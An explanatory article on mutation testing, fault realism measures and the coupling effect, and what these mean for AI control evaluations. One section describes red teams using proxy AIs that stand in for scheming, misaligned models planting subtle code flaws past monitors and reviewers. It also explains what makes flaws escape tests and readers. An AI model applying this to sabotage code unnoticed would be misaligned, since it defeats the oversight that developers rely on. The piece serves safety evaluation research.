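# Can AI systems insert subtle, realistic flaws, and what this means for control evaluations

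## Planted flaws in software and why AI evaluators study them

A planted flaw is a fault that a person, a tool or a model puts into a piece of work on purpose. Software testers have planted flaws in programs since the 1970s, mostly to find out whether their tests would catch them. A natural flaw is one made by mistake, while a person or model is trying to do the work correctly. The two kinds can look identical in a program's text, because a programmer who types the wrong comparison sign by accident produces the same line as one who types it deliberately.

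AI safety researchers have a newer reason to care about planted flaws. Language models now write much of the software at some companies, and those companies need to know whether their checks would catch a model that deliberately did bad work. One such company is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a sale of shares to the public, with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the filing puts Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September at more than 90%. Engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code line by line.

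The filing does not define a "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) gives an earlier figure with a clearer unit, putting Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase at over 80% in May 2026, up from single digits in February 2025. For review, the more important figure in the filing is average daily code per engineer, which Montoro reports was over 45 times the 2024 level in the three months to September 30. People presumably cannot read 45 times as much code as carefully as before, so more of the checking falls to automated tests and other models. Claude already helps review code at Anthropic.

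### Mutation testing on a four-line program

Mutation testing is the oldest systematic way of planting flaws. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton and date the first major publications to the late 1970s. The tester starts with a program and a test suite, which is a set of inputs and their expected outputs. If the program fails any test, the tester repairs it before continuing. A tool then makes many copies of the program, each with one small change. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a rule for producing such copies is a mutation operator. One typical operator replaces "and" with "or" in a condition. Mothra, an early mutation system for Fortran, had 22 operators.

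The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the suite may have a gap. The changes are small because testers assume that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones (the "coupling effect").

Here is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

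```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Suppose the test suite has one test, which calls min(2, 1) and expects 1, and the function passes it. The table shows three mutants of the function, taken from *Lecture 2* of a software engineering course, and the value each returns on that test and on two others.

| Change | min(2, 1), should be 1 | min(1, 2), should be 1 | min(5, 5), should be 5 |
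|---|---|---|---|
| "<" becomes ">" | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 5 |
| the "if" line disappears | 1 | 2 (wrong) | 5 |
| "<" becomes "<=" | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The ">" mutant returns the larger number instead of the smaller one, and the single test kills it at once.

Without its "if" line, the function always returns its second argument. This mutant is badly broken, but it survives the test min(2, 1) because the second argument is the smaller one. The test is weak because it never checks a case where the first argument is the correct answer. Adding min(1, 2) to the suite kills the mutant.

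No test can kill the "<=" mutant, by contrast, because its output is always the same as the original's. The mutant returns a where the original returns b only when the two numbers are equal. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, meaning one whose code has changed but whose behaviour hasn't.

The last column shows that equal inputs kill none of the mutants, although testing a comparison on them sounds like good practice. A test suite can also be weak in what it checks. A test that calls min(1, 2) and only confirms that it returns a number would pass on all three mutants. Whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong is called the test oracle, and a poor oracle can miss a flaw just as a poor choice of inputs can.

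### The mutation score

Testers condense the results into one number, the mutation score:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If min(2, 1) is the only test, it kills one of the three mutants. Another is equivalent and isn't counted, so the score is 1 ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.5. Adding the test min(1, 2) raises the score to 2 ÷ 2 = 1, the maximum.

Subtracting the equivalent mutants requires identifying them. This is easy for the minimum function, but the general problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike. People can judge individual cases, but the work takes longer as more mutants survive. In practice, according to *Sentinel* (2021), a paper on reducing the number of mutants, testers therefore usually compute the score as if no mutant were equivalent. The one-test suite then scores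 1 ÷ 3, about 0.33, and the improved suite scores 2 ÷ 3, about 0.67, even though the improved suite catches every real flaw. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) also defines the score as killed mutants divided by generated mutants, and notes that 100% is then usually out of reach. Readers therefore need to know which denominator each published score uses before comparing them.

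Running every mutant of Google's code against every test would be computationally infeasible, as *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) explains, so the company's tool makes at most one mutant per line and only in code that a developer has just changed. It picks surviving mutants at random and shows them during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it is merged. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that the total shown for a change is limited to seven times the number of files in it, because developers who had to work through too many mutants might stop using the tool. The author and the reviewers both see each mutant labelled as a mutant. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have noticed the same flaw unlabelled in an ordinary change.

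### Four properties of a flaw

That gap between tests and readers is one instance of a wider problem. People call a planted flaw "subtle" or "realistic" when they may have any of four properties in mind:

- **It is a real flaw.** Some possible input makes the program do the wrong thing.
- **It looks like a natural flaw.** It resembles the mistakes that programmers, or models, make when they are trying to get the work right.
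- **It escapes tests.** A given test suite passes despite it.
- **It escapes a reader.** A person or model who examines the work accepts it as correct.

The three mutants of the minimum function show that a mutant can have some of these properties without the others. Deleting the "if" line produces a real flaw that passes the test min(2, 1), but hardly any reader would accept a minimum function that ignores one of its arguments. The ">" mutant is an easy slip to make, and a hurried reader might well miss it, but any test with two unequal numbers exposes it. No test or careful reader would catch the "<=" mutant, because it isn't a flaw. If a study measured only whether mutants went undetected, this one would rank as the most successful of the three.

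Terms from the testing literature can blur the difference between hard-to-trigger flaws and changes that aren't flaws at all. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, call a mutant "stubborn" if it goes undetected even when test inputs reach the altered code. That definition covers hard-to-trigger flaws, but it also covers every equivalent mutant in code that the tests reach, so someone has to sort a set of stubborn mutants to find the real flaws.

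A single input that produces a wrong output proves that a flaw is real, but proving that a mutant is harmless requires an argument about all inputs. Researchers who need to be sure that their planted flaws are real can therefore keep only those that make some test fail. As a result, at least one known test catches every flaw in the collection. A study that withholds this test from the reviewer can still measure whether the reviewer misses the flaw when reading the code, but it can't show how well reviewers find flaws that no available test would have caught.

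It is hard to judge how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones, because samples of both are biased. Gopinath and colleagues point out that engineers who insert bugs by hand rely on their own ideas of which bugs are possible and where they occur. Automatic tools can insert only certain kinds of bugs. Collections of natural bugs include only those that somebody found, so they tend to favour faults that existing methods already detect. Studies of whether planted flaws are harder to spot than natural ones therefore compare them with natural flaws that people eventually spotted.

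No common type of study covers all four properties. Mutation testing records whether flaws escape tests, but not whether readers notice them. Comparisons of mutants with historical bugs mostly check whether the same tests catch both, which measures one kind of resemblance but not others, such as whether the code looks like something a person would write. Some developers plant bugs to train coding agents (models that edit and run programs by themselves) and measure how often an agent repairs a bug after being given its symptoms. That is easier than reviewing in one important way, since the agent has already been told that something is wrong. Experiments with reviewers do measure what readers miss, but a high miss rate alone doesn't show whether the flaws resembled natural ones, and it may not show whether they were flaws at all.

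### What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would catch harmful work if the system tried to produce it. In *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the exercise as a game between two teams. A red team prepares models that try to cause harm despite the safeguards. These models, which UK AISI calls proxy AIs, stand in for a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with those of the people who deploy it. A blue team runs the safeguards, such as monitoring the system's behaviour or requiring a person to approve important actions. If the harmful work is flawed code, the red team supplies the planted flaws, and the evaluation measures the miss rate, which is the share of flawed items that the safeguards let through.

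That rate depends on the flaws as well as the safeguards, so easily caught flaws make the safeguards look stronger than they are. In a hypothetical test, a red team submits 100 flawed programs, and reviewers catch all 90 that contain crude flaws but only five of the 10 that contain subtle ones. The overall miss rate is 5%, but a model that submitted only subtle flaws would get through half the time. Which figure applies depends on the kind of flaw the deployed system would plant. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) therefore requires, for a strong argument, that the red team be more capable than the system it stands in for, and acknowledges that no known method reliably demonstrates this.

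The measured miss rate can also be too high. Suppose 20 of the 100 programs contain changes that don't affect behaviour, like the "<=" mutant, and the reviewers accept those 20 and reject the other 80. The apparent miss rate is 20%, but the true rate is zero. Mutation scores have the same denominator problem, with tests in place of reviewers. Before reporting a miss rate, an evaluator needs to establish that the flaws were real and about as good as the system could make them. The second requirement is much harder to meet, and evidence on models' skill at planting flaws can help with it.

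### Ability and willingness

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency to behave in some way. A model can therefore be capable of doing something dangerous without being inclined to do it. Developers' own safety documents also draw this distinction, though only in a limited way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model before release, treats capability and propensity under separate headings. Its only propensity test is an honesty test that checks whether the model produces statements that contradict what it has learned.

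A model's ability to plant flaws and its tendency to do so have to be measured separately. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do when given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure. The chance that a model plants a flaw in a given piece of work and gets it past the safeguards is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. A control evaluation deliberately estimates only the second factor, because control research, as UK AISI explains, starts from the assumption that a model might be scheming, or hiding aims of its own, and tests whether the safeguards would hold anyway.

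Research in which people instruct a model to write faults, whether to improve a test suite or to train another model, also bears on that second factor. Writing convincing bugs on request is evidence that a model can do it, but not that it would do so unasked. Poor results are harder to interpret because the definition of capability includes the words "if it tried". A model that plants clumsy flaws may lack the skill, may have had poor instructions, or may not have been trying.

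## When an artificial fault counts as realistic

Judging whether a planted flaw is clumsy or realistic requires a standard. Software testers use a narrower one than the everyday word "realistic" suggests. Because their aim is to check their tests, they count two faults as alike when the same tests expose both, and they give little weight to how the faulty code looks.

### The competent programmer hypothesis

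Mutation tools make only tiny changes, which the founders of the method justified with two assumptions, one about programmers and one about tests.

The assumption about programmers is called the competent programmer hypothesis. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state that a program written by a competent programmer who understood the task is either correct or "close" to a correct program. They leave "close" to be defined separately for each programming language.

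The word "close" has long caused confusion. *A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) reports that students consistently ask whether it means close in text or in behaviour, and that the founders of mutation analysis had described it both ways. Gopinath and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on the same subject, use the textual meaning, in which a faulty program is within a limited number of edits of the correct one.

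The hypothesis describes where honest mistakes tend to fall. It doesn't imply that programmers make the particular changes a mutation tool makes. It also doesn't help us judge whether a planted flaw is realistic, because whoever plants one usually makes only a few edits to a working program. A flaw made this way is "close" to a correct program even if it looks absurd.

### The coupling effect

The assumption about tests is the coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). They wrote that test data that catches every simple error is "so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors" (quoted in *Mutation Testing Theory*). They had no proof, only experience with some Fortran programs. In those programs, their test data killed all of the more than 22,000 selected mutants, each with several changes.

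Offutt tested the idea further in *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* (1992). According to Liu's notes on that paper, Offutt calls a fault simple if a single change to one source statement repairs it, and complex otherwise. Offutt then separates two claims:

- **General coupling effect:** tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a large percentage of the complex faults.
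- **Mutation coupling effect:** tests that kill all the simple mutants of a program will kill a large percentage of the complex mutants, meaning those with several changes.

"A large percentage" is as strong as either claim can be, because people can construct complex faults that escape such tests.

The experiments supported only the claim about mutants. In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce summarise early results in which tests for single-change mutants killed up to 99% of mutants with two changes and 99% of sampled mutants with three. Offutt's abstract concludes that testing for simple faults implicitly tests for more complicated ones, which is broader than this evidence allows because both the simple and the complicated faults were artificial. Later experiments took up the separate question of whether mutants are coupled to bugs that programmers really made.

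DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, reports the same kind of experiment on six COBOL programs of 100 to 700 lines. The experimenters first built tests that killed every non-equivalent simple mutant. They then combined simple mutants at random into 300,000 pairs, and the tests missed only seven pairs that behaved incorrectly. Among 60,000 pairs that DeMillo calls correlated, the tests missed 23, including 19 from one program, a rate that was still tiny but about 16 times higher.

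Random pairs of mutations are a weak stand-in for complicated human mistakes, though, because a programmer who misunderstands a requirement isn't making two unrelated slips. If either change alone makes a program fail on many inputs, the two together usually will too, so one would expect a very high kill rate.

Budd and colleagues ran what they called a "beat the system" experiment on 11 programs from the testing literature, which had 25 known errors between them. An expert who knew the errors tried to write tests that killed all the mutants while leaving the program's own error hidden. The expert succeeded for five of the 25. Three of those five were omissions (a missing path, a missing computation and a missing clause in a condition), although omissions made up only 10 of the 25 errors. That makes sense, since a mutation tool works by altering existing code and can't directly target code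 that somebody forgot to write. The numbers are small, and the experiment was a deliberate worst case, so a tester who wasn't trying to hide the errors might have caught all of them.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce also point out that the coupling effect describes only tests that detect *all* simple faults. It doesn't apply to a suite that kills 80% of its mutants, and most suites leave some mutants undetected.

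In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) doubt that coupling automatically extends to errors in a program's scientific content, such as a calculation that no longer conserves energy. They made mutants of this kind for 12 small programs and found that only about 5% overlapped with the 1,250 mutants from a standard tool. But they measured overlap by comparing the mutants' code, while coupling depends on which tests fail. Two mutants with no code in common can still fail the same tests.

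In *Fault Classes and Fault Coupling in Boolean Specifications*, Okun, Black and Yesha use the phrase in nearly the opposite sense. They welcome the "infrequency of fault coupling", meaning that faults which tests catch separately seldom hide each other when they occur together.

### From a faulty line to a failed test

A fault can sit in a program for years without failing a test, because several things have to happen before anyone notices it. This function computes a postage price. Express parcels of 1,000 grams or more should cost 12, but the programmer has typed ">" where ">=" belongs:

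```
int postage(int grams, bool express, bool staff) {
    int price = 5;
    if (express) {
        price = 9;
        if (grams > 1000) price = 12;
    }
    if (staff) price = 0;
    return price;
}
```

A test exposes the fault only if all of the following hold:

1. **The test reaches the faulty code.** The parcel has to be express, or the comparison never runs.
2. **The program's state goes wrong.** This happens only at exactly 1,000 grams, where the price becomes 9 instead of 12. At every other weight the two comparisons agree.
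3. **The error spreads to the output.** If the sender is a member of staff, a later line sets the price to 0 and wipes the error out.
4. **The oracle checks the affected output.** A test that only confirms that the price isn't negative will pass.

Offutt and Hayes describe a method that estimates how testable a program is by assigning a probability to each of the first three steps, named execution, infection and propagation. The method leaves out the oracle, which can matter as much as those steps. Fuzzers, which run programs on generated inputs, typically detect little more than crashes. Gopinath and colleagues (2022) call a mutant "immortal" if such a weak oracle can never kill it. The postage fault is immortal in this sense because charging 9 instead of 12 doesn't cause a crash.

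Errors do get lost on the way to the output. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce cite an earlier finding that this affected one test in ten. They also work out how often one fault should cancel another. Suppose a fault in one function passes a wrong value to a later function, which has a fault of its own. If the later function has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are nᵐ possible versions of it. To hide the original error, a version must turn that one wrong value into the right output, and it can do anything at all with the other m − 1 inputs. There are nᵐ⁻¹ such versions, so if every version is equally likely,

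probability that the faults cancel = nᵐ⁻¹ ÷ nᵐ = 1/n

If every possible version of a function is equally likely, the chance that a second fault hides the first from a test is one half for a function that answers yes or no, and one in a thousand for a function that returns any of 1,000 prices. That assumption is unrealistic, because a slip in a sorting routine doesn't turn it into a random shuffle, but Gopinath, Jensen and Groce argue that the result still holds when they allow only versions with similar code. In 25 software projects, they found that tests which caught a fault on its own still caught it in combination with others more than 99% of the time.

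The formula leaves out faults that interact too closely to be treated as separate steps. For example, two typing errors in a line that swaps two values can together make the line do nothing, though neither error would do so alone. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce count such a combination as a new fault, because tests that detect each error separately are not guaranteed to detect it.

### Size in the text and size in behaviour

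The chain gives a natural measure of how hard a fault is to catch by testing. Suppose that parcels weigh between 1 and 2,000 grams, with every whole number equally likely, and that half of them are express and half come from staff, independently. The postage fault then produces a wrong price with probability

1/2 (express) × 1/2000 (exactly 1,000 grams) × 1/2 (not staff) = 1/8000

Offutt and Hayes call this share of inputs the semantic size of a fault, and "behavioural size" is a plainer name for it. They contrast it with syntactic or textual size, the smallest number of statements or tokens (single symbols or words of code) that someone would have to change to correct the program.

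A fault can be small by one measure and large by the other. Changing "price = 0" to "price = 1" in the staff line is also a one-token fault, but it gives the wrong price for every staff parcel, which is half of all inputs. Suppose instead that postage on February 29 follows its own complicated schedule, which the programmer forgot. The repair might take 20 lines, yet the program is wrong on only one day in 1,461. A tester who samples dates at random will find the one-token fault almost at once and will probably miss the 20-line one.

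The behavioural size of a fault also depends on the inputs. Offutt and Hayes give the example of a program that computes the mean of a list instead of the median. They describe this fault as large in the text but small in behaviour, because the mean and median agree for many lists. The two always agree for lists of one or two numbers but almost never for long lists of random numbers, and on those long lists the same fault is very large in behaviour. Offutt and Hayes recognise the general problem and say that the ideal measure would weight each input by how often users supply it.

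They go on to propose a definition of realism. A collection of artificial faults is realistic, on their account, if its behavioural sizes are distributed like those of real faults. A researcher can estimate the sizes by counting how many tests find each fault, using the study's own tests, random inputs or inputs that follow actual usage. In 1995 they had little data on real faults to compare with, but they did measure some artificial ones. Across 10 programs with 500 random tests each, the average mutant failed somewhere between 30% and 40% of the tests, depending on the kind of mutation operator. Such mutants are crude. A set of 55 faults that researchers had inserted by hand into C++ programs was more varied:

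| Share of tests that detected the fault | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 15 |
| 20–52% | 14 |
| 0.9–10% | 26 |

Offutt and Hayes considered the 15 easiest faults close to useless for experiments, though they admitted this was intuition. Any half-decent test suite catches these faults, so they can't be used to distinguish a good suite from a mediocre one. Faults that hardly any test detects have the opposite problem, because they make every suite look bad.

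Behavioural size may also explain why the coupling effect holds. Offutt and Hayes speculate that for every behaviourally large fault there may be textually small faults that cause failures on much the same inputs. Tests that catch the small faults would then catch the large one too. This would explain the effect for faults that cause frequent failures, but it offers much less reassurance about a fault that causes a failure on one input in 8,000, which an evaluator would call subtle.

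### The Ochiai coefficient

Two faults can each fail on 1% of inputs without sharing a single one, so researchers who want to compare an artificial fault with a particular real bug look at which tests each of them fails. In *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) use a strict version of this comparison, in which a mutant mimics a security vulnerability only if it fails exactly the same tests.

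The Ochiai coefficient gives partial credit:

Ochiai coefficient = shared failing tests ÷ √(tests the mutant fails × tests the real bug fails)

The coefficient is 1 when the two programs fail exactly the same tests and 0 when they have no failing test in common. Suppose a mutant fails tests 1, 2 and 3, and a real bug fails tests 2, 3, 4 and 5. They share two failing tests, so the coefficient is 2 ÷ √(3 × 4), or about 0.58.

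A high coefficient isn't quite the same as coupling. In this example, a tester who wrote only test 1 would kill the mutant and miss the bug. If the mutant failed only test 2, coupling would be perfect, because every test that killed the mutant would also catch the bug, but the coefficient would fall to 1 ÷ √(1 × 4) = 0.5.

The coefficient also depends as much on the test suite as on the two faults. If the suite contained only tests 2 and 3, the mutant and the bug would fail both and score a perfect 1. Adding ten copies of test 2 to the original suite would raise the coefficient to 12 ÷ √(13 × 14), or about 0.89, without changing either program. Sparse suites are a problem in practice. Many of the 45 vulnerabilities that Garg and colleagues studied fail just one test, so a mutant can match one of them exactly by failing only that test. Published scores, including those for mutants that language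 models write, are hard to compare unless the studies used the same tests.

The coefficient also doesn't measure how a fault looks to someone reading the code. One of Garg and colleagues' examples is a vulnerability that let a malicious file trap a program in an endless loop. The developers fixed it by adding a check that breaks out of the loop. A mutant of the fixed program changes "<" to "==" in that check, so the check never fires. The program then behaves as it did before the fix, and tests can't tell the two versions apart. But a reader of the original code had to notice that a check was missing, while a reader of the mutant can see an odd-looking comparison. Reviewers may not do equally well at these two tasks.

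An artificial fault may also resemble a real bug in its code but cause quite different tests to fail. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* compared the output of four fault-planting tools with real Java bugs and found that similarity in the code did not reflect similarity in behaviour.

### Why survivors are hard to count

All of these measures need tests that fail. A mutant that survives every test might be a very subtle fault or an equivalent mutant, and no algorithm can always tell which.

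The proof compares a program that runs some procedure Q and then returns 0 with a mutant that runs Q and then returns 1. If Q finishes, the two programs return different values. If Q runs forever, neither returns anything, so they behave identically. A tool that could always decide whether two programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether any procedure finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

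Budd and colleagues conclude that, for ordinary programming languages, no tool can always generate tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. If one could, any mutant that behaved like the original program on those tests would have to be equivalent to it. The tests would then settle whether any mutant was equivalent, which no method can do in general. Researchers looked for partial methods early on, including Baldwin and Sayward (1979) in *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations*.

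A count of surviving mutants is therefore only an upper limit on the number of faults that the tests missed. In DeMillo's COBOL experiment, 128 of the random pairs survived but only seven of those were faults, so the count was about 18 times too high. Of the correlated pairs, 68 survived and 23 of those were faults, so the count was about three times too high. The error varies so much within one experiment that researchers can't correct for it by dividing by a standard figure.

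Researchers often run the mutant and the original on many inputs and call them equivalent if they always agree. Li and colleagues, for instance, require agreement on 1,000 samples, together with a separate check. But sampling tends to miss faults of small behavioural size, which matter most here. The probability that N random inputs all miss a fault of behavioural size s is (1 − s)ᴺ. For the postage fault, with s = 1/8000 and N = 1,000, that is about 88%, so a researcher who relied on sampling alone would probably discard a real flaw as harmless. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 24,000 inputs.

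The difficulty grows as planted faults get subtler. Equivalent mutants have a behavioural size of zero, and Offutt and Hayes expected that mutation operators that tend to produce small faults would also produce many equivalent mutants. They checked this using data from an earlier study, where five operators whose mutants were known to require especially thorough tests produced about 23% of all mutants but 57% of the equivalent ones.

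## Experiments comparing artificial faults with real ones

To test whether mutants can stand in for real faults, researchers take programs with known, already fixed bugs, make mutants of the same programs, and run the same tests on both. The studies' headline figures for how often mutants match real faults range from about 1% to 73%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted as a match.

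### Faults written by hand

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults and with "hand-seeded" faults, which people had planted, in eight C programs. Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults that developers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven, known as the Siemens programs, had 137 to 513 lines each and 132 hand-seeded faults in total. Ten people wrote these faults, mostly without knowing of each other's work, and tried to make them as realistic as possible.

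Andrews and colleagues made mutants of all eight programs by replacing constants, swapping operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. Each program came with a pool of at least 1,000 tests. From each pool they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and recorded how many mutants and how many faults each suite caught. They treated a mutant as equivalent if nothing in the whole pool killed it. These are the averages:

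| Program | Origin of its faults | Mutants caught | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | real | 75% | 77% |
| Replace | hand-seeded | 93% | 67% |
| Printtokens | hand-seeded | 97% | 63% |
| Printtokens2 | hand-seeded | 99% | 93% |
| Schedule | hand-seeded | 96% | 66% |
| Schedule2 | hand-seeded | 96% | 63% |
| Tcas | hand-seeded | 90% | 79% |
| Totinfo | hand-seeded | 99% | 89% |

On Space, the suites caught mutants and real faults at almost the same rate. On every Siemens program, they caught a smaller share of hand-seeded faults than of mutants, by 6 to 34 percentage points. A single test picked at random from the pool had, on average, a 14% chance of catching a given real fault in Space but only a 3.5% chance of catching a given hand-seeded fault in the Siemens programs.

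No program had both real and hand-seeded faults, so the difference in how easily they were caught might have come from the programs. Andrews and colleagues address this by comparing the programs' mutants, which they made the same way everywhere. If Space were easier to test, or had better tests, its mutants should have been easier to kill than those of the Siemens programs, but they were harder to kill. Space therefore seems to have been harder to test, yet its real faults were still easier to catch than the hand-seeded faults in the Siemens programs.

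A typical test was four times less likely to catch the Siemens faults, which people had written to be realistic, than natural ones. This is weaker evidence of human skill than it first appears, because the creators filtered the faults, and removing the easy ones makes the rest look harder, whoever wrote them. They discarded about 38% of the original suggestions because at least 350 tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. Before filtering, then, people's suggestions were about twice as likely to be too easy as too hard.

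Andrews and colleagues mention the filter and take it as further evidence that the Siemens faults are unrepresentative. I draw a slightly different lesson from it. People and the filter together produced hard faults, and nobody knows how hard the faults would have been without the filter.

The evidence is also limited. All the real faults come from one program, Space, and the hand-seeded ones come from the seven very small Siemens programs. When Andrews and colleagues compared how easy faults were to catch in Space and in each Siemens program, only two of the seven differences were statistically significant, although the other five samples were small.

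### Coupling in larger programs

A later experiment did not closely reproduce the match on Space. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, by Just, Jalali and colleagues, reports that Namin and Kakarla used the same program and faults with a different mutation tool in 2011. They found only a weak correlation between killing mutants and catching real faults.

In 2014, Just and colleagues built a much larger collection of real bugs. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines, and found 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept a bug only if they could separate its fix from unrelated edits and had a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 357 bugs, which became the first version of Defects4J, a widely used collection. Somebody had therefore noticed every bug in it, and at least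 one known test catches each of them.

Their experiment imitates what happens when a developer discovers a bug:

1. Start with a test suite that passes despite the bug.
2. Add one test that exposes the bug, or strengthen an existing test so that it does.
3. Run both versions of the suite on mutants of the repaired program.
4. Count the bug as coupled if the improved suite kills at least one mutant that the old suite missed.

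Of the 357 bugs, 262 (73%) were coupled to a mutant. Coupling matters because a developer who had tried to kill that mutant earlier might have written the bug-exposing test before anyone ran into the bug.

Some of that coupling reflects only increased code coverage. A test that runs previously untested code will usually kill some mutants there, and a developer could have found the gap with an ordinary coverage tool, which shows the lines that no test runs. Just and colleagues therefore separated tests that reached new code from tests that only checked already-covered code more thoroughly. Tests that reached new code killed additional mutants 94% of the time, and 28 on average. The more thorough tests of already-covered code did so 59% of the time, and killed only two more on average. This second result is more relevant to subtle flaws, because those are often in code that the tests already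 run.

The 95 uncoupled bugs show what rule-made mutants miss. Just and colleagues thought that stronger or additional mutation operators would help with 32 of them. For example, one programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and others had passed arguments in the wrong order. They saw no obvious operator that would work for the remaining 63 bugs. In 37 of those, the algorithm was wrong, and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Another seven consisted of code that shouldn't have been there.

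A few of the others are good examples of subtle faults. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. Computer arithmetic has limited range and precision, so the product can come out as zero when neither number is. Another program had a table of codes for accented letters, with the wrong code for one letter. Only a test that looks up that letter can reveal the error. A mutation tool that replaces text with an empty string will break entries in the table, but it won't produce this wrong code.

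Google's researchers found nearly the same rate of coupling in industrial code, using 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go and almost 400,000 mutants. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, they also used a separate set of almost 15 million mutants to study how developers respond to mutants over time. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they tended to write for it, and the fewer new mutants in that file survived.

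For each bug, the researchers mutated the lines that the fix affected, both before and after the fix. They counted the bug as coupled if at least one mutant passed the tests on the buggy version but failed the bug-exposing tests on the fixed one. About 70% of the bugs (1,043) were coupled. The researchers conclude that mutation testing could have prevented these bugs. That is plausible, but it assumes that a developer would have acted on the right mutant and written a test much like the one that eventually exposed the bug, which the study couldn't check.

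They also examined 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs by hand. Better versions of existing operators might have helped with 14 and new operators with 13. No obvious operator existed for the other 23, which included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in high-level specifications. They write that mutation testing can help to check whether a program implements an algorithm correctly, "but not whether the correct algorithm is implemented". The Java collection's wrong algorithms are also faults of this second kind.

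### The suite-size objection

A test suite that kills more mutants also tends to catch more real bugs. Just and colleagues confirmed this with 35,141 automatically generated suites. For 182 of the 194 bugs they could analyse, suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than suites that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that this comparison ignored the number of tests in each suite.

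To see why that matters, suppose a program has 100 tests. One of them catches a real bug, and a different one kills an unrelated mutant. A researcher draws many random suites, half with 10 tests and half with 50. A 10-test suite has a 10% chance of catching the bug and a 10% chance of killing the mutant, while a 50-test suite has a 50% chance of each.

Across all the suites, those that kill the mutant catch the bug about 43% of the time, compared with about 25% for those that don't kill it. This difference arises only because suites with more tests are more likely both to kill the mutant and to catch the bug. Among the 50-test suites alone, the figures are about 49% and 51%, so killing the mutant no longer predicts catching the bug.

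Papadakis and colleagues applied this idea to 231 of the Defects4J bugs and 68 bugs in four C programs. For each bug, they combined the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew 10,000 random test suites of mixed sizes. They drew another 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the available tests. With mixed sizes, most correlations between a suite's mutation score and whether it caught the bug were between 0.35 and 0.75. With size fixed, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that most of the earlier correlation was due to suite size, and that using mutants in place of real faults in experiments "can be problematic".

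Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, replied on two grounds. (Four of the eight authors had also worked on the 2014 study.)

Developers write tests for a purpose rather than to reach a certain number. They may want to exercise a new feature or kill a mutant, and the suite grows as a result. If trying to kill mutants leads a developer to write more tests, and those tests catch bugs, then holding suite size fixed removes part of the benefit of mutation testing. Random sampling is also a poor imitation of how developers, or even test-generation tools, build a suite.

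The other ground is statistical. People usually read a correlation on a scale that ends at 1, but catching a bug is a yes-or-no outcome, and the correlation between such an outcome and a continuous score can't reach 1. If mutation scores follow a normal distribution, then

maximum correlation = φ(z) ÷ √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that catch the bug, z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites catch the bug, 0.58 when 90% do, and 0.27 when 99% do. It is equally low when very few do.

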